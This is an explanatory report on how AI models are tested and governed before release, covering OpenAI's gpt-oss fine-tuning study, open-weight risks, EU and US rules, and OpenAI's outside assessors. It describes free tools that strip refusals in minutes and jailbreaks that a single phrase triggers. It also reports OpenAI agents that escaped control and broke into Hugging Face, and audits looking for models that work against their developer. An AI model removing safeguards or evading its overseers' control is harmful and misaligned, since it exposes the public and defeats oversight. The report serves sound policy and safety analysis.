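### The two conditions for release

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both questions, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

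The first condition makes open release harder than closed release. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 while treating it as High capability in biology, because it could put safeguards around the model. An open model at the same level would have had no lasting safeguards.

The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little. A rival's launch can therefore make a model more acceptable to release without making it any less dangerous.

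OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which makes its conclusion more convincing. But even before the malicious training, gpt-oss was clearly better than competing models at finding errors in unpublished lab procedures. Amateurs are likely to get stuck on practical troubleshooting, so an average across the tests may understate the help gpt-oss added.

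### Small steps up to the threshold

Like the severity scales' moving baseline, the second condition can let risk build up in small steps. Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 50 points, the best open model scores 30, and developers regard a gain of 4 points as small. Five such gains would bring the best open model to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk a new model adds to that of existing models.

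OpenAI's first condition would stop this series at 50, but the second alone would let it continue indefinitely. The objection is therefore much stronger against developers who rely only on a comparison with existing models. But a threshold stops the series only if the developer doesn't move it, and OpenAI keeps its threshold private, so outsiders can't check whether it has changed.

OpenAI's threshold also doesn't bind other developers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports the Chinese company Moonshot's claim that its open model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects. Moonshot is describing its own product, and a model that is good at programming isn't necessarily as good at hacking. Still, the models a developer would use for comparison in 2026 are far stronger than those of August 2025,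 so a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss could now meet the second condition.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, and regular reviews of the combined effect of past releases. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. Z.ai's participation makes the proposal more notable because a lower threshold would restrict its own releases.

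### The case for openness

Supporters of open models reply that withholding them also causes harm. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine its internal workings, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Because the release can't be reversed, these users, like attackers, keep the model whatever its developer later decides, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in an evening.

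When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Some of the signatories profit when more people run open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument.

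The argument is weaker in biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software update. Most of the benefits of an open model, such as privacy and translation, also don't depend on knowledge of how to make a pathogen, so a developer could remove much of that knowledge and still offer people nearly everything they want from the model. In hacking, the useful and dangerous abilities are much harder to separate.

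### Safeguards in 2026

Removing a model's refusals used to take an expert. In a test described in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Financial Times reporters used a free program to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The program's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

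In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one such method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Given these counts, a developer should assume that a version without refusals will be available almost immediately, and that people won't need the skill to make it in order to use it. The counts don't measure harm, since many of the models may be near-duplicates and some users probably just want to write violent fiction.

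Hosting sites can still make altered models harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other uncensored models remained. Removing a model slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the original training data one of the most durable defences, since an attacker can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model are much weaker, and researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering also has limits, because a model with web search can retrieve the missing information.

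OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This suggests that a developer should measure the effect of filtering before claiming credit for it. The result doesn't contradict the case for thorough filtering, because halving the amount of biology is much weaker than removing the dangerous parts.

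### Tests by other developers

There is little evidence that worst-case fine-tuning has become normal practice. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before an open release, but their example of a model trained for biological and cyber misuse is OpenAI's 2025 study. They also say most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing ones.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, more people then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights last. This gave Z.ai a chance to find problems while it could still withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues say the company finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, but they don't say whether the evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. Without such a test, the early stages mainly show how the model behaves with its refusals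 intact, which attackers can remove as soon as they have the weights.

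## What law and public commitments require before release

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly wrote their own release rules and then judged whether they had met them. Lawmakers have begun to write rules specifically for AI models. The European Union's are the most detailed, but under them the developer still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

### The EU's adversarial testing duty

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models can do many kinds of tasks and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Regulators identify them mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which every leading model exceeded at the time.

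Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect each model and the machines it runs on. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

A developer who skips adversarial testing therefore breaks the law. But the article doesn't set a number of attempts, a level of attacker skill or an attack success rate that counts as failure. A company could rerun a fixed list of old jailbreaks and call that adversarial testing, but the regulator would have good grounds to object, because the law requires state-of-the-art methods and Nasr and colleagues have shown how much fixed attacks miss.

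The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the duties covered it but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission could enforce them by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

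### Robustness in high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or control safety functions in medical devices. To check robustness, testers would use stress tests to see how well a system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. They would also need adversarial tests to check cybersecurity, which includes resisting people who try to exploit the system's weaknesses, for example by tampering with its training data or designing inputs that fool it.

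Article 55 does not require models to be robust in general. It covers ordinary failures only if they create a systemic risk, so a chatbot that gets worse in long conversations might still comply.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles. One difficulty is that Article 15 doesn't give a number for "appropriate". Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late, and the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives the delay as one reason for changing the Act.

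Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its developer later changes its design significantly, so companies have some reason to launch early.

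Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers can do this assessment themselves for many uses, but some uses require an outside body to do it. From December 2027, a program that sorts CVs will need this assessment before release, but a model that can break into well-protected computers won't, unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

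### What signatories of the EU code promise

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

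The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. Signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. All signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

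The company first divides each risk into tiers. These must be measurable, be based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and with what safeguards. After testing the model, it compares the results with these criteria and adds a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, those abilities improve after the tests, or attackers get around the safeguards.

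Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. If it couldn't find one, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Under Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must judge a model's risk acceptable before they proceed. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and must add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead. The commitment covers development and use as well as sale, so a company can't keep an unacceptable model for its own staff.

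### Where the developer chooses the threshold

This rule can stop a release, but each company decides when it applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose the level of risk they accept but must define it beforehand, so that they can't adjust it to suit a particular launch.

Suppose two signatories each decide to release a model only if experts need at least a set time to find a universal jailbreak for hacking. The first company sets the minimum at four hours and the second at forty. Testers then break each model in six hours, the time the UK AI Security Institute needed for GPT-5.5. The first company can release its model and the second can't, although the models are equally easy to break. The first company's model would also fail if the company doubled its minimum as a safety margin, but the company chooses the size of that margin too.

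Setting the criteria in advance is still much better than the unpublished standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. A company that signs the code must write down its criteria and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that regulates these models. The Office could object that four hours is far too short. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to release it.

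METR (2025) published a template for the framework that a signatory must write. It draws mainly on the code and has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it mixes example wording with blanks for companies to fill in. A company can also revise its framework between models, which is often reasonable because tests go out of date. But a company that expects its next model to fail could loosen the criteria before testing starts.

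### Stopping a model after release

The European Commission can't veto a model before its launch, but it has strong powers afterwards. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to test the model and request access to its source code. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request safeguards. *Article 93* also lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

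The AI Office describes informal talks with developers as its first choice, and the European Commission says it may use its formal powers when talks aren't enough. Starting with talks makes sense when a test method is unclear or a document is missing, but it is much less suitable when thousands of people are already using a dangerous jailbreak. A recall would do little about an open model such as gpt-oss.

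### The June executive order

The United States has no federal law like Article 55. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order seeks about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

A month would be useful, since the UK institute was still running adversarial tests on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. But PPC Land (2026) describes the American review as voluntary, so a developer can decline it, or release a model that did badly in it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

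### State laws and a ban that lawmakers dropped

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the country's first law regulating the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were, though they don't have to hire any.

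The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but it doesn't set a standard that a model must meet. If a company has promised not to release a model above a certain risk, releasing one breaks the law. This makes company policies much more important than they were when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It also gives companies a reason to write vague policies. A state lawyer could easily prove that a company had ignored a six-hour limit, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards didn't "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is the wording in OpenAI's framework.

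California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety testing and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025, but the state dropped the ban when it brought the bill closer to California's current law. The final version takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

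A fair objection to these bans is that a developer can't tell in advance from the phrase "unreasonable risk" which test results are bad enough to prevent release. But courts apply similar language to other dangerous products, and regulators could have added detail later. Without a ban, a developer in either state can disclose a serious weakness and still release the model if its own framework allows this.

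### A lawsuit about testing

General laws can also affect a release. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and that the testing was a public nuisance. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. No court has ruled on these allegations.

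The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless a court finds a great many violations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he considers risky, and wants a judge to order changes to them. Such an order could restrict a model long before release. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. Even if true, that is a weak defence if OpenAI's tests were unsafe.

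### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four kinds of oversight the companies promised: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

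The accord goes further than California's law by including an outside audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so these details may come later.

The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires the board committee to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Taken literally, this is stricter than any of the laws, because it would cover even minor issues, such as a shopping chatbot that sometimes answers in rhyme. But the quoted clauses contain no deadline, so a company could release a model with a critical flaw and still say it was working on the repair.

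The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit | Stop to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced models | Adversarial testing | Mainly to the regulator | No, but the regulator can test | Restriction or recall after release |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Yes | Mainly to the regulator | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, under the company's own criteria |
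| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Enough to show compliance | Technical documents for regulators | For some systems | Yes, until the system passes its assessment |
| June executive order | Nobody (voluntary) | By the government | To the government | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | As the company's framework describes | To the public | No | Only if the framework promises one |
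| White House Accord | Nobody (voluntary) | Monitoring and audits | To the company's board | Yes | No |

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are an early sign of how the accord's promised outside audits might work. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI had also made a more specific promise on 12 September, when Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators who have the same access as employees.

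The blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of that pledge. The agreements are short pilots, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Zvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

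Apollo has the broadest task of the four. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against the company, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that this task is narrower.

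Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Zvi thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor might therefore hear about a serious problem and be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

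Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised that access. The three may resent their dismissal, but the terms OpenAI published support their criticism.

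OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms for embedded assessments yet. Those reasons justify starting with a pilot, but not treating it as fulfilling the pledge. The first assessments also deal mainly with training and internal use. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That should be more useful for understanding why OpenAI released one model and cancelled another.

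### Does any law name an unacceptable flaw?

These rules do not give a general definition of an unacceptable vulnerability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. It also defines a "critical safety incident", but as an event a company has to report rather than a flaw it has to fix before release. The EU code mentions jailbreaks and attacks that retrain a model, but requires only that safeguards be sufficiently robust against them.

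The closest any of these texts comes is a ban that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 5 of the AI Act. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January, in connection with its Grok tool, after such images appeared on the platform.

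The ban applies to systems built for this purpose, but also to ordinary systems with weak safeguards. A company may not put an ordinary system on the market if all of these conditions hold:

- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden output.
- They don't need to make significant technical changes to the system.
- The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

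This is very close to a legal definition of a critical and unresolved flaw. The flaw is critical because of the kind of image involved, whatever its score on a severity scale, and unresolved because adequate safeguards are missing. If an image generator refuses a plain request but complies whenever the user adds a certain phrase, and the company does nothing after a tester reports this, it would struggle to defend the release. A single strange result that nobody can reproduce wouldn't be enough to show such a flaw.

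The law still leaves room for judgement. The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Developers must consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards, but only those that need no significant technical modification. It isn't clear how this limit applies to open models. Removing a model's refusals is a technical modification, but a free program can do it in minutes, so a court might not consider it significant.

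None of these texts has an equivalent ban for jailbreaks that help people make biological weapons, although the potential harm is far greater. One difficulty is that weapons instructions are much harder to check than images, which an investigator can usually judge by looking at them. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by banning models that reliably give detailed answers to a fixed set of weapons questions, much as xAI's policy sets a limit of 1 in 20 on its own test set. They would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train their models to refuse those questions and little else.
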